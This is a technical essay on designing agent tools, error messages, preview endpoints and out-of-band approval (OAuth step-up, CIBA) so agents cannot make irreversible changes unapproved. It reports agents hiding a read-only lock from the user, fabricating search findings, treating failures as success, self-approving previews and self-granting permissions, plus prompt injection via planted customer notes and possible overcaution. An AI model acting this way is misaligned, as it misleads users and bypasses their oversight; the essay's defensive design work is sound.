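Training had made the model less careful with unfamiliar tools. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools, not before irreversible actions in general. To stop the model from tying confirmation to particular tools, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect and idempotence into the description that the model reads, and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated training conversations. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Violations per task also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

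Because the researchers changed the names and added the flags at the same time, the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how larger models respond, since none of the models tested had more than 4 billion parameters. Wang's experiment on duplicate effects, described in the first section, did find a large benefit from more informative tools, but those tools also had extra safeguards.

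Flags might also make a model too cautious. SamMorrowDrums says that models avoid "destructive" tools and lists this among the reasons for tool resolution, but gives no measurements. If this is common, a model that sees the flag on `manage_files` may avoid the tool even when it only needs to read a file.

A provider can state that `email_invoice` is irreversible in the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. Annotations are not a reliable way to inform the model. Even with a clear description, the model may call the tool without asking first, so a service that must not send unapproved emails has to hold them until someone approves.

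## Tool descriptions, error messages and responses that steer agents

A model reads a tool's description before calling it, an error message if the service refuses the call, and a response if the call succeeds. Each text joins the context the model uses to choose its next action. Gaikwad treats an error as the input to the agent's next decision. Providers therefore have reason to write and test all three texts as carefully as they design a tool's arguments.

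### Descriptions

The invoice service's schema originally described `delete_invoice` with the words "Delete an invoice." From that, a model can't work out whether the deletion is permanent, which invoices the tool accepts or whether a milder tool would do. A fuller description might be:

```text
Delete one draft invoice. The service refuses invoices already sent to
a customer. restore_invoice brings a deleted draft back within 30 days.
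Do not use this tool to tidy a list. Use archive_invoice instead, which
hides an invoice but keeps it.
```

A tool description should cover the tool's effect, its precondition, a case where the agent should not use it, and the safer tool to prefer. The effect should be in the description as well as in the schema's flags, because the model may never see the flags.

Many real descriptions lack this information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They sorted the defects into 18 types, of which the most common was a tool name that other tools also used (7,894 cases). In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, in 2,972 it didn't explain when to use the tool, and in 773 it left out side effects.

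They grouped the defects under four dimensions of quality and tested how much each one affects a model's choice of tool. For ten kinds of server, they kept the code the same, varied the description and sent 1,000 requests. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the choice.

| Dimension | Chosen when done well | Chosen when done badly | Difference in points |
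|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool is for and when to call it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy: whether the text matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness: parameters, return values and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

In a second test, each group contained five real servers that did the same job. Wang and colleagues rewrote only one server's descriptions in each group to meet their standard. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. They didn't report how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the gain from rewriting could be larger or smaller than 52 points.

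The experiments measured which tool the model selected, not whether the call did harm. A good description of a dangerous tool could increase harm by making models choose it more often. Completeness affected selection only about half as much as functionality, so competition for calls gives providers less reason to document side effects than to advertise what a tool is for. The experiments used gpt-4o-mini, which is now old, and newer models may respond to descriptions differently.

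Task results provide some further support. In *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025), Anthropic reports that Claude read transcripts of agents using the company's internal Slack and Asana tools, then revised the tools. On test tasks not used in this process, the revised tools outperformed versions written by Anthropic's researchers. In another case, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, until engineers changed the search tool's description. Anthropic advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, explaining jargon and stating assumptions, and to prefer a parameter name such as `user_id` to `user`. Anthropic's tests measured accuracy, so they also do not show whether better descriptions prevent damage.

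### Rewriting one error message

Agents often handle errors badly. When Microsoft labeled failed agent runs by their main problem, 79.9% involved an agent that didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty search result. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded.

Suppose an agent tries to delete invoice 1042, which the company has already sent to Acme, and receives this:

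```text
Error: operation failed.
```

If an error message doesn't include a reason, the agent can't tell whether the connection broke or a rule blocked the request, so it may try again. The first improvement is to state what the service refused and why: "The service refused to delete invoice 1042 because agents cannot delete sent invoices."

The agent also needs to know what, if anything, the refused call changed, since some operations fail halfway. The service can add "Nothing changed. Invoice 1042 still exists and its status is still 'sent'." If the service can't determine the outcome, it has to report that instead.

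The third addition is a true-or-false field for whether to retry, which Gaikwad recommends because models don't follow prose such as "try again later" consistently. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish temporary errors, where the agent can repeat the call, from errors it can fix by changing an argument and errors where it should stop and tell the user. They also warn that a state-changing operation may have succeeded even if the call timed out, so the field has to reflect whether a repeat is safe as well as whether it might work.

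Finally, the message needs a next step that the agent can carry out. The invoice service already has `request_deletion`, which passes the case to the bookkeeper. The finished error is:

```json
{
  "code": "INVOICE_ALREADY_SENT",
  "refused": "Delete invoice 1042. Agents cannot delete sent invoices.",
  "state": "Nothing changed. Invoice 1042 still has status 'sent'.",
  "retryable": false,
  "next_step": "Leave the invoice, or call request_deletion to ask the bookkeeper."
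}
```

The next step has the most experimental support. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) replayed multi-step tasks, made one call fail and varied only the error text. The five OpenAI models they tested could act only through the tools supplied with the task. Every message in this table began with the cause of the failure.

| Failure | Next step in the message | Tasks recovered |
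|---|---|---|
| Expired login | None | 82% |
| | Run a terminal command | 45% |
| | Call the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | None | 5% |
| | "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| | Wait a few seconds, then call the named tool again | 88% |
| Missing permission | None | 0% |
| | "Please re-authorize to continue." | 28% |
| | Call the login tool | 53% |

The agents had no terminal, so those told to run a command often gave up, even though they had a login tool that would have worked. The most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, recovered in 75% of trials when the error message gave no next step, but in only 6% when it contained the command. Xu and Wu attribute this to newer models taking written instructions more literally. In 150 popular MCP servers, 62 of the 67 next steps given in login errors were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. A server can't detect whether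 its caller has a terminal, but every caller can use the server's own tools.

The wording of an error message made almost no difference when the fault was visible in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, so providers should concentrate on messages for failures the agent can't diagnose alone. For rate limits, the uninformative message "Operation failed." led to recovery in 59% of trials, far more often than a message that accurately stated the cause, presumably because agents tried again. Retrying was harmless in the experiment because the rejected call had never reached the service, but retrying a payment with an unknown outcome could charge the customer twice.

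The provider also doesn't control how the harness presents an error. When Woo and colleagues left temporary errors in the tool's result, where they normally appear, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then had the harness add a user message with the error and the right next step. This raised success on one benchmark's explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but brought no measurable gain on another benchmark.

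### Errors that invite a workaround

An accurate error message can still lead an agent to do the wrong thing. If the service returns only `Cannot delete: status is "sent"`, an agent trying to delete duplicates may try to change the status to "draft" first. The service has to block that change too, but better wording can make the attempt less likely.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes two agents that encountered read-only files. One recognized the lock but continued its work without telling the user about it. The other told the user, offered to prepare the change as a patch for someone with write access, and stopped. If the tool's message suggests the second response, the agent doesn't have to think of it.

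Direct instructions seem to stop agents more often than explanations do. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) measured how often agents declined to answer a question after a search tool refused their request in different ways. Two agents, Haiku and Qwen3-8B, declined on average 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. After a soft warning, they declined only 29.2% of the time, because they relied on the passages they could still see. A third agent, Search-R1, almost never declined. It searched more after a refusal, and in 72% of the resulting wrong answers it reported a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen. The agents were answering questions, so these figures don't measure how often a blocked agent does something harmful.

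A refusal can also direct the agent to a person. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, describes the denied access in its error so that the agent can ask the user for that permission. But one of its settings lets the agent add the permission itself and try again, which the paper calls "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log. Xu and Wu's results on missing permissions suggest that agents would often take such a route if an error message included it. In their test, the agents never recovered when the message gave only the cause, but recovered in about half of trials when it named the login tool. Logging in was the right repair there, but the provider of a live service should name a route to more access only if any caller may take it.

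*LEANGUARD* tested more informative refusal messages while keeping enforcement the same. Some agents saw only that their call had not run, while others also saw the rule it violated and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With the rule and hint, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Four of the five models completed more tasks, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%.

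The system can also search for a similar call that the rules allow. If an agent with 40 units left in its budget tries to spend 70, it can suggest 40 instead. The search found an allowed alternative for 88 of 252 refusals caused by an argument's value. An invoice service could include such suggestions in its errors, but only where the alternative would still do what the user wanted. A customer owed a $70 refund shouldn't get $40 just because that amount passes the check.

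### Responses after success

After a bulk deletion, a response of `{"status": "success"}` leaves the agent to assume that the service did exactly what it asked. A more useful response would be:

```json
{
  "requested": 3,
  "deleted_count": 2,
  "deleted": [
    { "id": "1038", "customer": "Acme", "total": "$40.00" },
    { "id": "1041", "customer": "Acme Holdings", "total": "$40.00" }
  ],
  "not_deleted": [
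    { "id": "1042", "code": "INVOICE_ALREADY_SENT" }
  ],
  "undo": { "tool": "restore_invoice", "available_for_days": 30 }
}
```

The agent can now see that Acme Holdings is a different customer and restore invoice 1041. It also has no reason to tell the bookkeeper that all three invoices are gone. Gaikwad likewise recommends a separate result for each item in a batch.

The service has to build this response from what it changed, not from what the agent requested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found several tools in simulated test environments whose responses didn't match what they had done. One returned "executed successfully" without writing anything. A banking tool ignored requests to stop a payment from recurring but still reported an update, and an airline tool cancelled reservations without releasing the seats. An agent that receives a false success message has less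 reason to check the result than one that receives an error.

Long responses can also mislead an agent when they are cut short. Anthropic limits tool responses in its coding agent, Claude Code, to 25,000 tokens by default and recommends that shortened responses include advice on narrowing the search. If the agent will use the results to decide what to delete, including the total count is just as important. Otherwise, an agent that sees the first 50 of 300 customers may conclude that invoices for the other 250 belong to nobody.

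Anthropic also found that Claude retrieved information more precisely when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers. This conflicts with the earlier advice to use random identifiers so that a mistyped one matches nothing. A service can return both the identifier and the customer's name, as in the response above. `delete_invoice` could then require both and refuse the call if they don't match.

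### Why text cannot guarantee anything

Better tool text makes good calls more likely but can't rule out bad ones. A model's next call depends on its training and on everything in its context, and the tool provider writes only part of that context. The same sentence can therefore affect models differently, as the search refusals did with Haiku and Search-R1.

Testing can show that a model rarely ignores a warning, but not that it never will. Even rare failures add up. If a model ignores the warning with probability *p* on each risky call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* calls is

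1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after 1,000 risky calls. Some callers, such as a nightly script, never read a tool's descriptions or messages, so only a check in the service's code can provide a guarantee.

In *LEANGUARD*'s tests on customer-service tasks, agents that had the company's policy only as text made at least 33 state-changing calls that the formal rules forbid, while agents whose calls were checked against those rules made none.

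But enforcement covers only the rules that someone has turned into code. An AI judge, whose verdicts are only approximate, also considered parts of the policy that the formal rules left out. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the check and 6.5% with the check and hints. For rules that code can't evaluate, a provider has to rely partly on text.

### Overwriting cells in Excel

In February 2026, the technology writer Nicolas Bustamante published a comparison of three AI agents that edit Excel spreadsheets. According to gu-log's *Someone Took Excel AI Agents Apart, Piece by Piece* (2026), they handled cells that already contained data in three ways:

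| Agent | Protection against overwriting |
|---|---|
| Claude in Excel | The tool refuses by default |
| Shortcut | The system prompt prohibits it unless the user asks, but the tool allows it |
| Microsoft Copilot | None |

Claude's `set_cell_range` tool has an `allow_overwrite` argument that is false by default. If the agent tries to overwrite existing data, the call fails and returns the contents of the cells. The agent then shows the user what the change would replace and asks whether to continue. If the user agrees, the agent repeats the call with `allow_overwrite` set to true.

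*Safety enforcement belongs in tool design, not system prompts* quotes Bustamante's summary of the design, "the blocking is in the tool, the consent is in the prompt". Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude warns users before overwriting data. The evidence about Copilot is weaker because Bustamante asked the agent what it would do, and models can be wrong about their own tools.

Claude's design only partly passes the replace-the-caller test. A caller that leaves `allow_overwrite` at its default can't overwrite existing data through this tool. But any caller can set the argument to true on its first attempt, so asking for the user's consent still depends on the model following its prompt. The agent also has a general tool, `execute_office_js`, for jobs that its structured tools can't handle, and code run through it could overwrite cells directly unless it goes through the same check.

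A provider could strengthen the block by replacing the true-or-false argument with a code that the tool returns only when it refuses to overwrite cells. If the code worked only for those cells and their current contents, no caller could overwrite data without first receiving a list of what the overwrite would erase. That still wouldn't prove a person had seen the list.

### Hostile and self-serving text

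Attackers can also exploit agents' willingness to follow tool text, for example by planting instructions in a customer's note. Gaikwad recommends putting outside text in its own field with a record of where it came from, and keeping it out of tool descriptions, so that the model doesn't mistake it for the service's own guidance.

A provider can write a description to attract calls meant for a competitor's tool. The model can't see the code, so it has little way to tell an accurate description from an exaggerated one. Agent builders can limit this by grouping tool names by provider and approving a fixed set of tool definitions, so a provider can't change a description unnoticed.

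Builders can also filter error messages. Xu and Wu used a small model to remove every suggested next step before the agent read the message. This brought the recovery rate from expired logins back up to 82%. Filtering all 949 surveyed messages that contained a next step cost nine cents. But the filter would also remove useful advice about rate limits, and an attacker may be able to mislead the filtering model.

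Checks outside the model limit the harm hostile text can cause if it gets through. *LEANGUARD* ignores claims in tool results when deciding whether a customer has approved an action, so planting the note "the customer agreed" in a result doesn't authorize anything. In tests with instructions planted in material the agents read, the system cut the attack success rate from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents in those tests had no permission to make changes, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

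## Preview and validation endpoints

A preview is a call that reports what an operation would do without doing it. Providers also call it a dry run, a simulation or a validate-only mode. Some previews check only whether the caller has permission, while others list every record that would change.

### What a call can establish in advance

Suppose an agent is about to delete customers from the invoice service with a filter. A call made beforehand could establish up to four things:

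- The request is well formed, so the date in the filter is really a date.
- The caller has permission to delete customers.
- The business rules allow it, for example because none of these customers has an unpaid invoice.
- The deletion would remove these particular customers, along with these draft invoices and scheduled payments.

Only the last can reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong customers. Existing interfaces stop at different points:

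| Interface | What a successful call establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EC2 `DryRun` | The caller has permission | What the operation would destroy |
| Google Ads `validate_only` | The request passes validation | The result |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The server would accept the request and store this object | What other programs would then do |
| Price quote | What a purchase would cost | Whether the offer will last |
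| Expiring hold | The item is reserved until a stated time | Whether to buy it |

In EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, a dry run of a deletion returns the error `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not, according to AWS's *terminate-instances*. An agent therefore has to interpret `DryRunOperation` as meaning that the permission check passed. The same page describes dangers that this check can't reveal. Deleting a server can also delete its attached storage. If a request covers servers in two zones and one server has deletion protection, the request reports failure but still permanently deletes the servers in the other zone.

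A service that follows AIP-163, Google's `validate_only` convention, checks a request as if it were real and returns the response it would have given. The `validate_only` field in Google's Ads API returns errors but no results, so an agent can't tell from the name which kind of preview it will get.

Kubernetes runs programs across groups of servers. Its *KEP-576* (2018) specifies that, for a dry run, the server performs the normal checks, fills in defaults, merges changes and returns the final object without storing it. The server leaves randomly generated identifiers blank because the real request would produce different ones.

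Quotes and holds matter most when several purchases have to fit together. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a €1,500 travel budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but they exceed the budget, and the flight is non-refundable. Two quotes would have shown the €1,600 total before the agent bought anything. Two expiring holds would also have kept both offers available while the agent checked the total. But a hold changes state, because nobody else can book the seat in the meantime.

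Few API providers advertise any kind of preview. Lane (2026), in *Seventy-One APIs Will Let You Try A Call Without Committing To It*, found a machine-readable dry-run mode at 71 of 26,568 providers. The true number is higher because the survey missed undocumented modes, and Lane says the detector needs auditing. Lane also distinguishes a dry run from a sandbox, which is a separate environment with its own data and so can't show which of today's customers a filter would match.

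### Deleting inactive customers

A bookkeeper asks an agent to delete inactive customers. The agent takes "inactive" to mean no invoice in the past 90 days and calls `preview_delete_customers` with that filter. The service returns:

```json
{
  "filter": { "no_invoice_since": "2026-09-06" },
  "would_delete": {
    "customers": 212,
    "draft_invoices": 37,
    "scheduled_payments": 9
  },
  "sample": [
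    { "name": "Northside School", "last_invoice": "2026-08-30" },
    { "name": "Hill Street Bakery", "last_invoice": "2023-02-11" }
  ],
  "not_checked": ["The mailing-list company may delete its own copies."],
  "token": "pv_q81zc7",
  "expires_in_seconds": 600
}
```

Customers with scheduled payments are probably not inactive, and Northside School turns out to pay once a year. The agent changes the filter to two years and calls the preview again. This time the service reports 140 customers and no scheduled payments, and returns a new token. The agent passes that token to `commit_delete_customers`, which takes no other argument, so the agent can't commit a deletion that the service hasn't previewed.

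The closest published convention is Google's *Criteria-based delete*, for deleting thousands of records with a filter. Its preview returns an exact or estimated count and a sample of about 100 records, which may be random. A random sample will reveal a badly wrong filter, but it can easily miss a few exceptions. If 9 of 10,000 matching customers have scheduled payments, a random sample of 100 has about a 91% chance (0.99⁹) of including none of them. The invoice service therefore counts related records across the whole set and puts the most recently active customers first in the sample.

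### What the token must bind

The token is a random identifier for a record of the preview that the service keeps. That record has to contain four things:

| Bound to the token | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The agent previews the two-year filter and commits the 90-day one |
| Affected set | The service also deletes a customer who began to match after the preview |
| Data version | The service deletes a listed customer who has since placed an order |
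| Caller | Another agent finds the token in a log and uses it |

The token should also expire and work only once.

Dcycle's *Bulk Delete by Filters* endpoint requires a `filter_hash` from an earlier call that listed the matching purchases. Dcycle promises to delete "exactly what the user saw", but the only mismatch its documentation describes is a change in the filters. If a colleague adds a matching purchase after the list call, then as documented, the hash would still be valid and the service would delete the new purchase even though the user never saw it.

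Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up cloud infrastructure, ties its previews to a version of the data. It can save a preview, called a plan, to a file and, according to HashiCorp's tutorial, perform "exactly these actions" later. The file includes a serial number that rises whenever Terraform saves a new snapshot of its records. As the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, Terraform rejects the plan unless that number matches the latest snapshot.

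This check can be too strict, because a plan can go stale even when nothing meaningful has changed, according to another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*. It can also miss changes, because if someone alters a server by hand, Terraform's records and the serial number stay the same until Terraform next updates them.

### Closing the gap between preview and commit

A colleague may enter an order for one of the 140 customers in the ten minutes before the token expires. A conditional write, like the required `version` argument of `update_invoice`, prevents changes based on outdated data.

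In HTTP, the version label is called an ETag, and the client sends it back in an `If-Match` header. In Spryker's *Handle concurrent requests with entity tags in API Platform*, the server returns 412 if the record has changed and 428 if the request lacks a required label. By contrast, Google's *Resource freshness validation* shows a delete request with an optional label. A caller that omits the label gets no protection, so a provider has to require it to guarantee protection.

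As with the check on an invoice's status, the service has to check the version and delete the customer in a single step, which a database can do like this:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id = 'cus_4t9w' AND version = 7;
```

If this deletes no rows, the customer has changed or gone, and the service can cancel the whole batch.

A version number on the customer's record may not be enough. A new order goes into a different table, so the customer's version could stay at 7. The service could raise that number whenever a related record changes. It could also recalculate the preview at commit time. If *D*(*s*, *a*) is the set of changes that the arguments *a* would cause in state *s*, the service previews in *s* and later commits in *s*′ only if

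*D*(*s*′, *a*) = *D*(*s*, *a*).

The comparison has to include related records, and the service has to block other changes until it finishes the deletion. This takes more work than comparing version numbers, but unrelated changes in the database no longer make the preview stale.

### Previews that an agent can skip

In Google's convention for deleting with a filter, a `force` field controls whether a call previews or deletes. The default is safe because omitting the field returns a preview, but a caller can set `force` to true on its first request. Gaikwad gives a similar example of a request to archive a project. With an `X-Dry-Run` header, the response shows that archiving would close 14 tasks and notify 6 people. Without the header, the same request archives the project immediately. Optional previews like these help a careful agent, but they fail the replace-the-caller test.

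A preview flag is also dangerous if the server doesn't recognize it. Pelisse (2018), in *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers*, urged Kubernetes developers to add the parameter early, so that older servers wouldn't accept dry-run requests and carry them out. Google Cloud's *Method* page for purging user events from a data store warns that `force` isn't supported yet and that every call deletes permanently, whereas in another Google Cloud API, a purge with `force` set to false only returns a count. Callers can also put a flag in the wrong place. Maia (2021), in *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service*, reported that calls still changed live data after `validate_only` was set on the client object.

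A separate preview tool avoids these problems. If the server doesn't have `preview_delete_customers`, the call fails and no customers are deleted. The harness can also let the agent call the preview tool freely, as when a provider splits `manage_files`.

### The Agent-First Tool API

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) makes previews one of six phases in a tool's operation. In its example, an agent wants to create a maintenance ticket for "the downtown branch". The tool searches for the branch and finds two candidates, and the agent chooses between them. The tool then previews the ticket, including the assigned worker, creates it, and reads it back to verify the result. The sixth phase is recovery, in which a failed call returns the cause and a suggested correction.

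They also sort tools into three modes. Read tools have no side effects, write tools change things within the caller's own area, and commit tools have irreversible or wider effects, such as publishing content to every store. Commit tools must always have a preview, but the protocol explicitly allows other tools to skip it. Of the 85 tools in the work-order system that Pan and Hou studied, 40 are write or commit tools, but only 25 offer a preview.

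If an action needs approval, the system saves its arguments and uses them when it resumes. Pan and Hou don't describe any check that the underlying data has stayed the same.

They gave one model, MiniMax-M2.7, 50 tasks with an ordinary API and with theirs:

| | Ordinary API | Agent-First API |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Successful recoveries from errors | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |

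The experiment doesn't show how much previews contributed, because the new API also had search by description, richer responses and suggested next steps. The fall in invented identifiers points to search as a major cause. All the tasks came from a single company system, and the experiment measured completion rather than damage. The token and time figures also conflict. In the main comparison, the average task used 680 more tokens and took 1.5 seconds longer, but a later table reports savings of 680 tokens and 1.3 seconds per task.

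### Effects that a preview misses or causes

A preview endpoint can't reliably predict what will happen in external systems. Knative is software that runs services on Kubernetes, and its *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* warns that a dry run contacts no external systems and starts no programs. A service can therefore pass the dry run and still fail to start.

Kubernetes handles one version of this problem by not returning partial previews. Its server can call outside programs, known as webhooks, before it accepts a request. If one of them isn't declared to support dry runs, Kubernetes rejects the dry run without calling that webhook. The invoice service instead lists what it couldn't check, which is more useful as long as the agent doesn't read "not checked" as "no effect". An agent builder could also use the mailing-list company's own preview, if it has one, but would have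 to check each tool separately for such a feature. Trofimov and Novikov note that no standard MCP annotation can declare a quote, a dry run or a hold.

Previews can have side effects. For Amazon's encryption-key service, AWS bills each dry run as a normal request and counts it toward the caller's limits, so such a preview, like the paid credit check, isn't a read. Other services preview an operation by running it in a database transaction and then rolling it back, as Mintlify's *validate operation* page describes. The rollback restores the records, but it can't recall an email that the code sent, and in PostgreSQL it doesn't give back an invoice number drawn from a sequence.

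A preview also discloses data. An agent that is allowed to delete customers but not view them could read their names in the preview's sample. Google's *Authorization checks* requires services to check permission before validating a request, because even an error message can reveal that a record exists. The invoice service should also require permission to read everything its preview returns.

Finally, an agent can approve its own preview, because it receives the token and can use it immediately. A program that makes both calls in a row may never show the preview to the model. Like the overwrite code suggested for Excel, the token doesn't prove that anyone considered the effects. If the bookkeeper's approval is required, it must reach the service through a channel the agent can't write to.

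### When no person reads the preview

Even if nobody looks at the preview, the token limits the deletion to a fixed list of customers. If their data changes before the deletion, the service refuses it. The preview also gives the model facts it didn't have when it chose the filter, such as the nine scheduled payments, and the model may correct itself. Pan and Hou's experiment can't show how often that happens.

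Code can also act on the preview. Pan and Hou's system raises an action's risk level if it would affect more than ten records or can't be undone, and requires approval once the level is high. Over four weeks and 1,247 write and commit calls, it raised the level unnecessarily 23 times. Pan and Hou don't report how many risky calls it missed. A service could apply the same limits at commit time without a separate preview, so the limits alone don't justify building one.

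A preview is more useful to the agent builder's harness, because the harness can compare it with the conversation. If the bookkeeper asked the agent to remove "the dozen or so customers who left last year" and the preview lists 212, the harness can stop the agent before it uses the token.

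## Confirmation and extra authorization enforced by the service

A preview token can't prove that a person saw the preview, and a `confirm` argument proves even less. Suppose the invoice service lets agents pay suppliers with this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_supplier",
  "description": "Pay a supplier. Set confirm to true only after the user agrees.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
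      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_eur": { "type": "number" },
      "confirm": { "const": true }
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "amount_eur", "confirm"]
  }
}
```

The service refuses any call without `confirm`, but the agent fills in the value itself, as it does with `allow_overwrite` in Claude's Excel tool.

A real confirmation meets three conditions:

- The service refuses to carry out the operation without it.
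- The agent cannot produce it.
- The person who gives it sees the operation that the service will carry out.

The `confirm` argument fails the second condition. An approval prompt in the harness fails the first, because the service will accept the same call from a program that never shows the prompt. Amazon's S3 storage service has a setting called MFA delete that meets the first two conditions but not the third. With the setting on, a caller must send a one-time code from an authentication device to permanently delete a stored version of a file. An agent can't generate the code, but the device shows only digits, so an owner who reads the code out to an agent can't tell from the device which file the agent will delete.

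To meet the second condition, a service needs out-of-band confirmation, meaning approval through a channel the agent cannot write to. Several existing standards provide parts of this.

### Demanding a fresh login

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The person logs in at an authorization server and approves the access. The server then issues an access token, which the program sends with each request. A token's scopes, such as `invoices:read`, specify the kinds of access it allows.

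In step-up authorization, a service requires stronger or fresher proof of a person's consent before one sensitive operation. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, standardized a version in which the service requires a stronger or more recent login. One of their examples is a shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain threshold. If the person's last login is too old, the service refuses the call with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and a `max_age` field. A value of 300 means the person must have logged in within the past 300 seconds. Another field, `acr_values`, can require a particular login method. The harness sends the person to the authorization server with these requirements. After the person logs in, the server issues a new token that records the time and method of login, and the harness repeats the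 call. The agent can't get around the time limit by renewing its token automatically, because renewal doesn't change the recorded login time.

The new token shows that the person logged in recently, but not what they agreed to. If the bookkeeper logs in so that the agent can pay a €40 bill, the agent can use the same token to pay other bills for the next five minutes.

### Asking on the person's own device

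Client-initiated backchannel authentication (CIBA), specified in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), moves the approval to a separate device, often a phone. The program sends a request directly to the authorization server with a hint that identifies the person, such as an email address. The server immediately returns an identifier for the request and contacts the person's device. The program can then request the result at intervals, and receives `authorization_pending` until the person responds. If the person approves, the program receives a token. If the person refuses, it receives `access_denied`, and if the person takes too long, it receives `expired_token`.

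The person's answer goes from the phone to the authorization server, so an agent without access to the phone can't supply it. But the person may not see what they are approving. The request can include a `binding_message`, a short text or code that appears on both devices so that the person can check that they match. CIBA makes this message optional, but the Australian identity scheme ConnectID (2026) requires it in its own version of CIBA for requests to share identity details. The program requesting approval also supplies the message, so a harness could send "Pay Acme €40" while requesting a token that allows any payment.

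### Naming the transaction

A scope such as `payments:write` can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, therefore added a field called `authorization_details`, which describes the operation as structured data:

```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1840.00" },
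  "creditorName": "Acme Paper",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
}]
```

The authorization server asks the person to approve these details and makes the approved version available to the service, which can reject any other payment. CIBA requests can carry the same field. If the details pass through the person's browser, someone could alter them, so the program has to sign them or send them to the authorization server directly.

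A general-purpose harness won't know which details a particular service needs. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, a draft standard from August 2026, proposes that the service include them in its refusal. The draft also distinguishes three reasons for refusing a valid token:

| Error | What the token lacks |
|---|---|
| `insufficient_scope` | Permission for this kind of operation |
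| `insufficient_user_authentication` | A login that is recent or strong enough |
| `insufficient_authorization` | Approval of this particular transaction |

European law already requires banks to tie approvals to particular payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) makes payers prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This produces a code that the bank accepts only once. For online payments, a rule called dynamic linking ties the code to the amount and the payee. The bank must show both to the payer, protect the display from tampering, and reject the code if either changes.

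Batches of payments are harder to protect. The rule ties the code for a batch to its total amount and its list of payees, and according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A code tied only to the total and the payees would stay valid if an agent swapped the amounts for two payees, so an invoice service should tie the approval to the full list of payments. Another question to the European Banking Authority concerned card payments whose final amount is unknown when the payer approves them. For its own charges, a service could have the person approve a maximum and ask again if the price exceeds it.

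The Council of the EU adopted new payment legislation on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Most of the new regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, as the payments software company Finologee explains, so banks still have to follow the existing rule.

### Paying one supplier

A bookkeeper asks an agent to pay a €1,840 bill from Acme Paper, but the agent chooses Acme Holdings by mistake. An invoice service could combine these standards as follows:

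1. The agent calls `pay_supplier`, which no longer has a `confirm` argument, and the harness forwards the call with the agent's ordinary token.
2. The service looks up the supplier's name and bank account in its own records. It finds no approval for this payment, so it returns `insufficient_authorization` with the details that need approval. No money moves.
3. The harness sends those details to the authorization server in a CIBA request that identifies the bookkeeper.
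4. The bookkeeper's phone shows a payment of €1,840 to Acme Holdings. The bookkeeper notices the wrong name and declines.
5. The harness receives `access_denied` and tells the agent, which asks the bookkeeper what was wrong. The agent then calls the tool again with Acme Paper's identifier, and the service returns new details.
6. The bookkeeper approves the new payment with a fingerprint, and the authorization server issues a token for it.
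7. The harness repeats the call with that token. The service compares the payee, account and amount with the approved details, makes the payment and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changes the amount to €18,400 in the last step, the comparison fails. If the harness alters the details in the third step, the phone displays the altered version, and an approval of that version won't match the original payment. The design passes the replace-the-caller test because another program with the agent's ordinary token can't make the payment without the bookkeeper's approval.

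The service has to enforce single use itself, because Zehavi's draft allows programs to reuse tokens. In the draft's example, a token for recurring debits of up to $100 also permits a debit of $80.

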